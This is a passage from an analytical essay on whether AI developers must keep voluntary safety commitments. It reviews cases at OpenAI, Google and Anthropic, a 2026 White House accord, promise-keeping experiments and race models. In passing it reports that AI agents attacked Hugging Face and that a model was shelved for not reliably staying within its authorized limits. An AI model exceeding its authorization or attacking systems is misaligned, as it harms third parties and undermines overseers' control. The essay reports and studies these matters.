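The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never got anywhere near 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would settle the matter. Closing the team made it hard to believe that OpenAI would provide the compute in the three years it had left to do so.

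OpenAI never announced that it was dropping the pledge. That summer its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as what it had said the year before. The new version is not a share of a fixed amount of computing, which could make it more demanding. But it is also much easier to meet, because the original pledge was for research on a specific problem, while "safety efforts" might include running the filters on a commercial chatbot.

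A company that openly revises a commitment at least has to say why. OpenAI treated the new version as a restatement, so it gave no notice of the change and no reasons for it. The researchers who joined the team because of the compute probably have the best complaint. There were few of them, OpenAI knew who they were, and some may have turned down other jobs. They could hardly demand that OpenAI fund the project forever, but they could reasonably expect it to tell them early that the compute wasn't coming.

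### A safety report that came three weeks late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that sets out what a model can do, where it fails and how its maker tested it. Google had signed the White House commitment to publish reports on significant new releases, and its researchers had helped propose model cards in 2019.

When Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch asked about the missing model card in early April, Google's Tulsee Doshi told him the company regarded the release as experimental. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. But at the time of her comments, Google had already opened the model to paying subscribers and users of its free app.

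Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and added more detail later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the documentation meager and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

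This is variant B with late performance. The White House text sets no deadline, so Google can argue that a report after three weeks still counts. But people use such a report mainly to decide whether and how to use a model, and anyone who made that decision in March did so without it. Google's other argument, that the release was experimental, is weaker because Google chose that label itself. If a developer can postpone its report by relabeling a release that millions of people can use, it has in practice committed to reporting only on models it chooses to call finished.

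Google could easily have avoided most of the complaint by writing on 25 March that it would publish the card in mid-April and that nobody should assume the model had passed any particular test.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Under its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it published a new version with an exception. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it would have to:

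- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The exception makes the framework a narrower form of variant C, because it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards for only one reason and under stated conditions, whereas a general right to revise lets a developer lower them for any reason it publishes. OpenAI also published the clause before using it, and doesn't appear to have announced an adjustment under it since. Anyone who relies on the framework now can take the exception into account, which nobody could do with the unannounced change to the compute pledge.

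If several developers adopt similar conditions, the conditions protect less than they appear to, because the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone else. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 100 and three careful developers are all at 80. A fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 40. Each of the three may then drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fourth. Each can also say that its own change adds little risk, since the fourth developer's model is already out. If all three do this, there are four poorly protected models instead of one, and criminals have more places to try.

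Anthropic wrote such an exception before OpenAI did, in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Whether a rival's conduct morally excuses a developer depends largely on whether the developer made its promise conditional, and by April 2025 both companies had done so in writing.

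Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized a different part of the revision. He said OpenAI had narrowed its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models, those it has trained further for a particular purpose, and had left this out of its list of changes. If he is right, outsiders who read only the list would have kept expecting tests that OpenAI no longer planned to run. METR explained that developers reserve the right to update their frameworks partly because they expect to learn more about the risks and about evaluation. That is a good reason to let developers revise their frameworks, but it doesn't justify leaving a change off the list.

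### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they might be, and listed the protections each level needed. The company wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

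Anthropic also promised to update its published policy before acting on any change. This is the stricter reading of a right to revise, but Anthropic didn't say how far in advance it would publish. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level at which a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objected that the standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had followed its procedure, but outsiders had little time to read the change and respond before the release.

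Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The company now separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It no longer committed to pausing whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company said it would instead publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it called public goals and not hard commitments. It would also publish Risk Reports on its models every three to six months and have outside reviewers examine some of the reports.

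Anthropic gave three main reasons:

1. Evaluations often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation.
3. A single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements by itself.

Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

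These reasons don't all support the same change. Unclear evaluations are a reason to redesign the thresholds, which Anthropic could have done without making a pause depend on its lead. The change in politics is a better reason because it was new. In 2023 the company could hope that laws would soon hold its rivals to similar rules, but by 2026 it had much less reason to hope so. Anthropic already knew about competition when it made the commitment, although it may have underestimated how fast its rivals would move.

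Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change suggested that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with models' capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually without anyone ever raising the alarm. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz's dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise was about the same change.

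This case is variant C, and Anthropic met some of its exit duties much better than others. It explained the change at length, Karnofsky answered critics in public, and the company replaced what it removed with the Roadmap and the reports. But it gave outsiders no notice. Pacific Bell gave more than five months' notice before ending a policy that mattered much less to people outside the company. A few months' notice would have let employees who had joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment argue against the change or look for other work. Legislators could have used the time to consider writing a pause rule into law. Anthropic's reasons don't explain why it couldn't wait, unless it expected to need the new policy almost immediately.

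### Commitments that developers kept at a cost

A developer that keeps a commitment gets less attention than one that drops it, so the published cases probably make the record look worse than it is. Anthropic partly kept a commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it explained that it hadn't established that the model needed the stricter protections but could no longer rule it out, so its policy called for them. The protections included classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous material about weapons and block it. Anthropic kept this rule even though classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. However, it had just narrowed the security standard.

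OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, is a larger example. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI treats a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused any internal work on it that didn't meet the company's strengthened controls. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and Axios reported that only a small group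 of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The version OpenAI began selling two days later refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI thus gave up training time and the chance to sell its most advanced cyber tools widely. It had a right to revise its framework, as in variant C, and largely did what the framework required. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was planning to rewrite its safety rules while it was still applying the existing ones. OpenAI also decided for itself which safeguards were adequate for a Critical model.

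It is hard to tell how much the commitment had to do with any of this. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had many other reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the prospect of lawsuits. The same is true of a later decision. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI would have had good reason to hold back such a model even without a published framework. Restraint is better evidence that a commitment binds when the company wanted to go ahead, and OpenAI may not have wanted to in the summer of 2026.

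### Pledges to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers take in embedded evaluators (people from an outside organization who work inside the company) and that companies and governments coordinate on how fast to proceed. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but that statement did not commit xAI to anything.

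Anthropic's pledge is closest to variant B. If Anthropic carries it out, evaluators already inside the company could examine the fourth model without a new invitation. Altman's pledge is unusual because its content depends on Anthropic's. If Anthropic admits two evaluators with access to everything, OpenAI has to do about the same. But if Anthropic later removes those evaluators, OpenAI could say it has nothing left to match. People who want both companies to continue would do better to get a separate commitment from each, with its own end date.

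The matching has the advantage of giving OpenAI's pledge an identifiable promisee, Anthropic, which accepts a burden partly because it expects its main competitor to do the same. Anthropic could object if OpenAI quietly did less, but it could also release OpenAI from the pledge.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page document with President Trump. Its title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The passages that The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quoted describe four layers of protection:

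1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

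Commentators have disagreed about how firmly the companies bound themselves. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, complained that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout, and the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also used "should" when paraphrasing the four layers. But the word doesn't appear in the sentences The Tribune quoted, or in the longer extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Those extracts list the layers as instructions beginning with verbs such as "Implement" and "Empower", so any "should" would have to be mainly in the words that introduce the list.

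The last sentence matters more. Recommending controls and audits would not by itself be a promise, but the signatories added that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is also firmer than the 2023 commitments, which the companies only said they "intend" to keep in effect.

The two texts also differ on when the commitment ends. In 2023 the companies said their commitments would last until regulation arrived. In 2026 they wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that they were committed to the steps "regardless of whether this is required". A new law therefore wouldn't clearly end the accord, and the quoted passages don't give the companies a right to revise it. All this makes the accord a form of variant B.

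The word "joint" in the title is some evidence for the kind of commitment Gilbert describes, in which no party can withdraw alone. So is the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards together. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the signatories also wrote that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which reads like six separate commitments.

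Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also quotes him as saying that it was "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms more plainly as press ahead and "police yourselves". A president can't create a moral obligation for a company by announcing that it has one, but Trump's description matters because he was the other signatory and said publicly how he understood the document. If the executives didn't dispute that understanding, Atiyah would probably say that they made a promise. Owens would also require that they intended to make one, and "committed to doing this" suggests that they did.

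Under the accord, an external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is different from testing the model. A developer could cancel the outside biological-weapons test before its fourth release and still comply by hiring an auditor to confirm that its internal monitoring runs properly. It could also choose and pay the auditor itself. The National Law Review noted that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish their findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this sort of gap a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although she runs a firm that sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules.

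AI Central also objected that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, signing the accord in September 2026 changed very little in the companies' daily work, but it may have changed what they would owe if they stopped. A company that had only a practice of hiring outside evaluators, as in variant A, has now said that it is committed to external assessment, as in variant B. That commitment could become a burden if the company later wants to stop.

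The accord probably didn't displace a law that Trump would otherwise have supported, since he had rejected legal guardrails before the signing. Duball called the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. The case for variant D, in which the government holds back from legislating because of the accord, would be stronger if members of Congress now dropped a bill and cited the accord as their reason.

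The accord also leaves out some important companies. Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and didn't sign the accord. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which is broadly favorable, asked what would happen if a new developer declined to follow the standard. The signatories could then be bound to do work that a strong competitor doesn't do, because their commitment doesn't depend on competitors doing the same.

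### What followed the accord

The accord has no deadlines, so a signatory that still had no external auditor in December 2026 wouldn't have broken it. Outsiders also have little to check, because the companies don't have to name their auditors or publish their reports. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the 2023 commitments and suggested a public progress report, but the accord's drafters didn't act on the suggestion.

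Legislation and a federal report may supply some of the missing detail. In October California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would address many of the same issues as the accord. A federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

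Crowell & Moring pointed out that competitors that meet regularly to set standards may face antitrust complaints, which could also give the companies a reason to stop. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A court order to end the signatories' meetings would plainly excuse them from meeting, but not from keeping their own auditors, which each company can do without talking to its rivals.

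In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were among ten AI companies that joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, had not signed this one. The Paris call comes closer to the fourth outside test than the White House accord because it covers testing of the models themselves. But "some" testing does not specify how many models, so a signatory that allowed testing of its first three models under the Paris call but not its fourth could still say that it had permitted some.

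## Experiments, models and field studies on the effects of a duty to continue

It is hard to tell from the record whether commitments changed any developer's behavior. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by letting some people make promises, giving others no chance to, and comparing how the two groups behave. Their results concern how bound people feel and how harshly others blame them for backing out. These results cannot show that a duty exists, because a promise might bind someone who breaks it without hesitation, but they help predict what would happen if courts, legislators or the public held developers to a duty to continue.

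### Why people keep promises to strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired students anonymously to play a game once. Player A could opt out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, then B could take $14 and leave A nothing, or could roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 whatever the result, and gave A $12 unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one. Outsiders may be in a similar position when a developer reports finding no dangerous abilities, because they can't tell whether it looked hard.

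A purely selfish B never rolls, whatever B has said beforehand. But when B could first send A a written message, 67 percent of B players rolled, compared with 44 percent when nobody could send messages. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. In another version, each player received $7 if A opted out, and messages from B raised the share who rolled from 25 to 49 percent. Across both versions, 79 percent of the B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but didn't.

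The promises didn't necessarily cause that whole gap, since players who already meant to roll were presumably more willing to say so. The comparison between 67 and 44 percent is more reliable because the experimenters decided who could send messages. Concern about what the experimenters would think doesn't seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a rerun under a double-blind procedure designed to rule out that concern.

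The wording of the messages mattered a good deal. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as if they couldn't communicate. Perhaps people feel less bound by a sentence that somebody else wrote for them. If so, a company that signs a text drafted for sixteen signatories may feel less bound than one that sets out its own plans, though a company can have a duty without feeling bound by it.

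Charness and Dufwenberg's 2006 explanation was that people dislike letting others down. They asked the B players to guess how strongly the A players expected a roll, and those who rolled gave higher guesses. But the decision might have influenced the guess, because someone who plans to roll may assume that others expect it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectation. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if they were randomly picked to choose. He then gave half of the choosers a different partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been told, but the partners didn't know which pairs had changed. A chooser could therefore face someone who expected a roll because of another player's promise.

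Choosers who had promised to roll and kept the same partner rolled in 73 percent of cases. Those who had promised but were then paired with someone who had received a promise from another chooser rolled in 54 percent, hardly more than the 52 percent who rolled for a new partner who had received no promise. Yet choosers thought that a partner who had been promised a roll by someone else expected one almost as strongly as the partner they had promised themselves. They apparently cared about keeping their own word and very little about expectations someone else had raised.

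On this evidence, the developer in variant A may feel no obligation even if everyone expects a fourth test, since it never promised one. Vanberg's switched players also resemble new managers who inherit a predecessor's promise. The new managers who cut Anna Feinberg's pension may not have felt bound by a resolution they hadn't passed. But the analogy fails legally, because the company that owed her the pension was still the same company.

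Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied the recipient's expectation instead of the promise. They ran a similar game with 280 students in Los Angeles. After one player had sent a message and the other had decided to trust him, a random device determined whether the sender could pay. The odds that he could were either five in six or one in six. Both players knew the odds, but only the sender learned the outcome. A recipient facing one-in-six odds expected little, so a sender who could pay but kept the money would disappoint her less.

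When senders had promised to pay and were able to, they gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Senders who hadn't promised gave about the same with either device. Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that people respond to an expectation when their own promise supports it, and compared this with promissory estoppel, which also requires a promise. The effect was small, at 60 cents out of a possible $12. The claim that expectations matter only after a promise is still tentative, because the effect was not significantly larger after a promise than after small talk, though it was larger than after no message.

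### Relying on a promise to make it stick

Stone and Stremitzer (2020) examined reliance directly in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*. They had 210 students play a game in which one player could send the other money at a cost of $3 to himself. In the main version, the players could first exchange promises to send the money. The recipient then chose to invest zero to six units before the other player decided whether to send it. If the other player was going to keep his promise, investing one unit was most profitable and any more was wasted. If he broke it, a recipient who had invested all six units got nothing.

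In an experiment by Stone and Stremitzer, players were more likely to keep a promise the more the recipient had invested because of it. Recipients expected this and invested too much, to make the other player feel guiltier about breaking the promise. Another version of the experiment added a rule modeled on promissory estoppel, which made players who broke a promise compensate a recipient who had relied on it. Recipients then overinvested less, because they no longer had to rely on the other player's guilt.

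Officials could do something similar by closing their office's own testing programme, which makes it more awkward for the developer to stop. Relying on that awkwardness would be risky, especially in variant D, where the developer made no promise and may not feel the pressure. A contract with a notice period would protect the office better, and the office could keep its staff until the developer signed.

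The students in these experiments spent small sums and decided alone. In a company, one person may write the policy, another may cancel a test it requires, and both may think their first obligation is to the shareholders. So the experiments are a better guide to how a safety researcher will feel about a broken commitment than to what the board will do.

### How observers judge a retreat

Even a board that feels no obligation may care about blame. Political scientists call the disapproval that leaders face for backing down "audience costs". In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) asked American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The United States did not intervene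 in either story, but about half of the respondents who read about the threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of those who read the other story.

If people judge companies the same way, they will blame a developer that drops an announced test more than one that never planned any, even though neither has tested its model. Some of Tomz's respondents may have disliked the threat itself rather than the retreat. That would make his result a weaker guide to safety pledges, because few people would object to a promise to test a model.

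Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that respondents punished a president less for retreating if the president said that new information had changed the decision. This gives a developer a reason to explain itself when it drops a commitment. But the explanation may not be worth much, since respondents could not check the president's information. A developer could similarly cite tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

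*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009), a marketing study, examined similar reactions to a retailer whose conduct conflicted with its statement about social responsibility. People thought the retailer more hypocritical if it had made the statement before the conduct came to light than if it made the statement afterwards. They thought it less hypocritical if it had warned them that it might fall short. A right to revise a policy may likewise protect a developer's reputation without helping anyone who relied on the policy.

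The public can also think badly of people who do some good for mixed motives. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), Newman and Cain described a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter to get close to a woman who worked there. People judged him more harshly than a man who did the same thing at a coffee shop, where his efforts helped nobody in need. They seem to have compared the shelter volunteer, but not the other man, with someone who volunteers selflessly. The effect weakened when the researchers reminded people that the alternative was to do no good at all.

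This reaction could hurt a developer that tests for biological weapons partly to win customers, while a rival that tests nothing and claims nothing escapes attention. The public would be mistaken to treat the two developers this way.

None of these studies measured how much the blame would harm an AI developer. Disapproval in a survey doesn't hurt a company much until customers, employees or legislators act on it.

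### Whether to start: an invented example

Blame and legal penalties both make it worse for a developer to end a safety commitment, so a careful developer will consider them before making one. The following gains and losses are invented figures in a single unit, say millions of dollars.

A developer is considering paying for two years of outside testing. In year one, it will gain a net 1, because the goodwill is worth more than the testing costs. In year two, there is a 60 percent chance that it will gain 1 again and a 40 percent chance that it will lose 6, perhaps because a rival has caught up and delay has become expensive. The developer will learn which outcome it faces just before year two begins.

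If the company is free to stop, it will stop when the news is bad, so starting is worth 1 + (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.6. If it must continue whatever happens, starting is worth 1 + (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 6) = −0.8, so it won't start. If it may stop but has to spend 1 on notice and an orderly handover, starting is worth 1 + (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 1) = 1.2.

Suppose a government office plans around the testing. The office gains 4 if the testing continues, loses 5 if it stops without warning, and loses 1 if it stops with enough warning for the office to adjust. Relying on the developer is therefore worth (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 5) = 0.4 without warning, and (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 1) = 2.0 with it.

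| Rule | Developer's expected gain from starting | Office's expected gain from relying | Does the work begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exit without notice | 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Exit with notice | 1.2 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Compulsory continuation | −0.8 | 4.0 if the work began | No |

Giving notice lowers the developer's payoff by 0.4 on average and raises the office's by 1.6. If continuation is compulsory, the developer doesn't start, so the office gets nothing. The office would do best under this rule if the developer started anyway.

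This result depends on the bad year being fairly likely and bringing a large loss. If its chance were 25 percent, starting under compulsion would be worth 1 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 0.25, and the developer would go ahead. The developer would break even at a chance of two in seven, or about 29 percent. It would also go ahead if it lost 3 instead of 6 in the bad year. A duty to keep publishing a short safety report is therefore unlikely to deter developers from starting, but a duty to keep delaying releases might.

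The example also assumes that nobody pays the developer to accept the duty. If the office paid it 1 for a binding two-year contract, the developer could expect to gain 0.2 and the office 3.0. Their combined expected gain under compulsion is 3.2 with or without the payment, the same as with notice. But without the payment, compulsory continuation puts so much of the cost on the developer that the developer won't volunteer.

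Finally, the example gives everyone zero if the developer never starts, although a developer that doesn't test may still release a dangerous model. It also assumes that the duty binds only volunteers. If a law covered every developer, none could avoid the duty by never starting.

### A race in which developers can bind themselves

Developers might accept a binding commitment without being paid if their rivals accepted it too. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) explored this with a mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. At each step a developer can take precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

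Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, so *s* is 1.5, and that the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Count the prize as worth 1 per unit of time to a developer that wins it alone at normal speed, and ignore the small costs along the way. The possible results are then:

- Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each.
- Two unsafe developers get there faster but lose everything half the time, so each gets 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375.
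- An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster, which is worth 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Each developer does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. This conflict arises whenever the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), here 33 to 78 percent. When the risk is higher, safe work spreads without enforcement. When it is lower, fast, unsafe work is the best outcome for everyone in the model.

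Han and colleagues placed these choices in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. When developers could punish all unsafe work effectively and with little loss to themselves, they also suppressed it at low levels of risk, where it is beneficial under the model's assumptions. Han and colleagues then let two developers agree before the race to work safely throughout, with the agreement holding only if both accepted it. Either the other developer or an outside institution slowed down a developer that signed and then cut corners, but developers that refused to sign faced no penalty.

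With this choice available, developers mostly refused to sign and worked fast when the risk was low. In the lower part of the conflict range, most signed, kept the agreement and punished those who broke it. At higher risks, most worked safely without signing. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers signed and then broke the agreement. An institution that imposed the penalties produced similar benefits.

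These developers accept a duty to continue because each gets the other's restraint in return. The same duty would have deterred the developer in the invented example. Those that sign and punish cheats work unsafely against a rival that hasn't signed, so their commitment is conditional from the start. The White House and Seoul texts bind each signatory regardless of what its rivals do, and neither imposes a penalty. Han and colleagues consider the penalty essential, so their results are not evidence that those pledges will work.

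The model is little help in deciding when a developer should be allowed to leave, because its risks and costs stay the same throughout the race. Nobody ever learns that a test is useless or that continuing has become much more expensive. The model also assumes that somebody can see who has cut corners, and that a disaster harms only the developers. If it included members of the public whom a disaster might kill, fast work would be best for everyone only at much lower levels of risk, and perhaps never.

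### Chemical plants and clean air

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a health, safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Members had to take part, but there were no penalties for breaking the code. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that the code made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

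The members kept taking part in Responsible Care, as the association required, but this did little for the people living near their plants. A duty to continue could have the same result if the commitment is general enough. A developer with a duty to "work with external experts" could keep meeting with them for years after it stopped letting them test anything.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies follow through on commitments to police their own legal compliance. They looked at American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made such a commitment. Sites were more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of complying with the law.

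Surveillance helped while threats didn't, possibly because a company under threat wants credit for making a commitment, whereas a company under inspection faces consequences for what inspectors find. Safety pledges that governments obtain by hinting at legislation may therefore not be kept, particularly if nobody inspects the work afterwards. But Short and Toffel's results may not carry over to a developer that volunteers for work no law requires, because clean-air law already bound the sites they studied, which had volunteered only to police themselves.

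### Would developers promise less?

Critics often object that a duty to continue would discourage developers from making commitments or lead them to word them more vaguely. The invented example shows how the first effect could arise. The second is also plausible, because a court could easily find that a company broke a promise to "have an outside body test every release", but could hardly ever find that it failed to seek "appropriate external input". German employers began adding reservations to bonus payments after courts treated repeated payments as binding. But developers already hedge pledges that no court has enforced, so vagueness has other causes, and nobody knows how much a duty would increase it.

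Discouraging promises can also help. Suppose ten developers pledge two years of testing, and six will continue while four will stop without warning. With the earlier figures, an office that relies on all ten gains (6 × 4) − (4 × 5) = 4. If the four already know they will stop, a duty to continue would keep them from pledging, and the office would gain 6 × 4 = 24 from the other six. But if none of the ten knows how year two will go, and each faces a 40 percent chance of a very bad year, the duty would deter all of them and the office would gain nothing.

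So the effect of a duty depends largely on how much developers can foresee when they make a commitment. A duty that allowed for unforeseen changes, such as the political one Anthropic cited, but not for competition a developer already knew about, would deter fewer honest developers from making commitments than a duty with no exceptions.

A promise that anyone can drop at will is still some evidence of what a person will do. Most of the students who promised to roll did so, though they faced no penalty for breaking their word. Defenders of a duty to continue therefore go too far when they reply that such a promise is worthless. It does become worthless to the office in the example once the chance of an unannounced stop passes four in nine, or about 44 percent. At 50 percent, relying on the pledge without notice is worth (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 5) = −0.5, so a sensible office would ignore it. With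 notice, relying on it is still worth (0.5 × 4) − (0.5 × 1) = 1.5.

The freedom to stop without notice can also hurt the developer. Suppose its goodwill comes from people who trust the pledge, and without their trust the testing loses 1 a year. If the developer can stop without notice and there is a 50 percent chance that it will, nobody trusts it, and it has no commercial reason to start. If it has to give notice at a cost of 1, people trust it, and starting is worth 1 + (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 1) = 1. The cost of leaving makes the commitment more valuable to the developer. SB 53 doesn't produce this benefit, because it requires no notice before a change.

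### Fixed terms, notice periods and safe harbors

A developer that is unsure about the future can make a commitment that expires. It might write, "An outside body will test each of our next four models." Outsiders would know when they needed other arrangements, and the developer wouldn't have to keep running a test ten years later if it had become useless. Counting models is better than counting months, because a developer whose commitment ends in December could hold back a dangerous model and release it untested in January. The developer would also have to define "model" carefully, or it could use up its commitment on four minor updates.

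A notice period suits a commitment without an end date, but a long one can deter a developer from starting, just as a duty to continue can. In the invented example, a bad year of testing costs 6, or 0.5 a month if the cost is spread evenly. If the developer had to keep testing for six months after giving notice, stopping would cost it 3, and starting would still be worth 1.6 − (0.4 × 3) = 0.4. With nine months' notice, stopping would cost 4.5 and starting would be worth −0.2. This developer would accept a notice period of just under eight months at most.

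If the office needs a year to rebuild its testing team, someone has to cover testing for the remaining months. The office could pay for that testing, or the developer could hand over its test materials so the office needs less time. The developer could also delay the release until the office is ready, though this may cost more than running the test.

Legislators could add a safe harbor, which protects a company from specific liability if it meets stated conditions. For example, a law could provide that starting outside tests creates no duty to continue them, as long as the developer gives six months' notice, publishes its reasons and clearly identifies the models that no outsider has tested. A cautious company could then start testing without fearing that it could never stop. Legislators could limit the protection to commitments that name the test and the models it covers, which would give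 developers a reason to be specific.

The protection should cover only claims that the developer wrongly stopped testing. If it also covered harm from the model, a developer could give notice, wait six months and release a dangerous model without being liable for the harm it caused.
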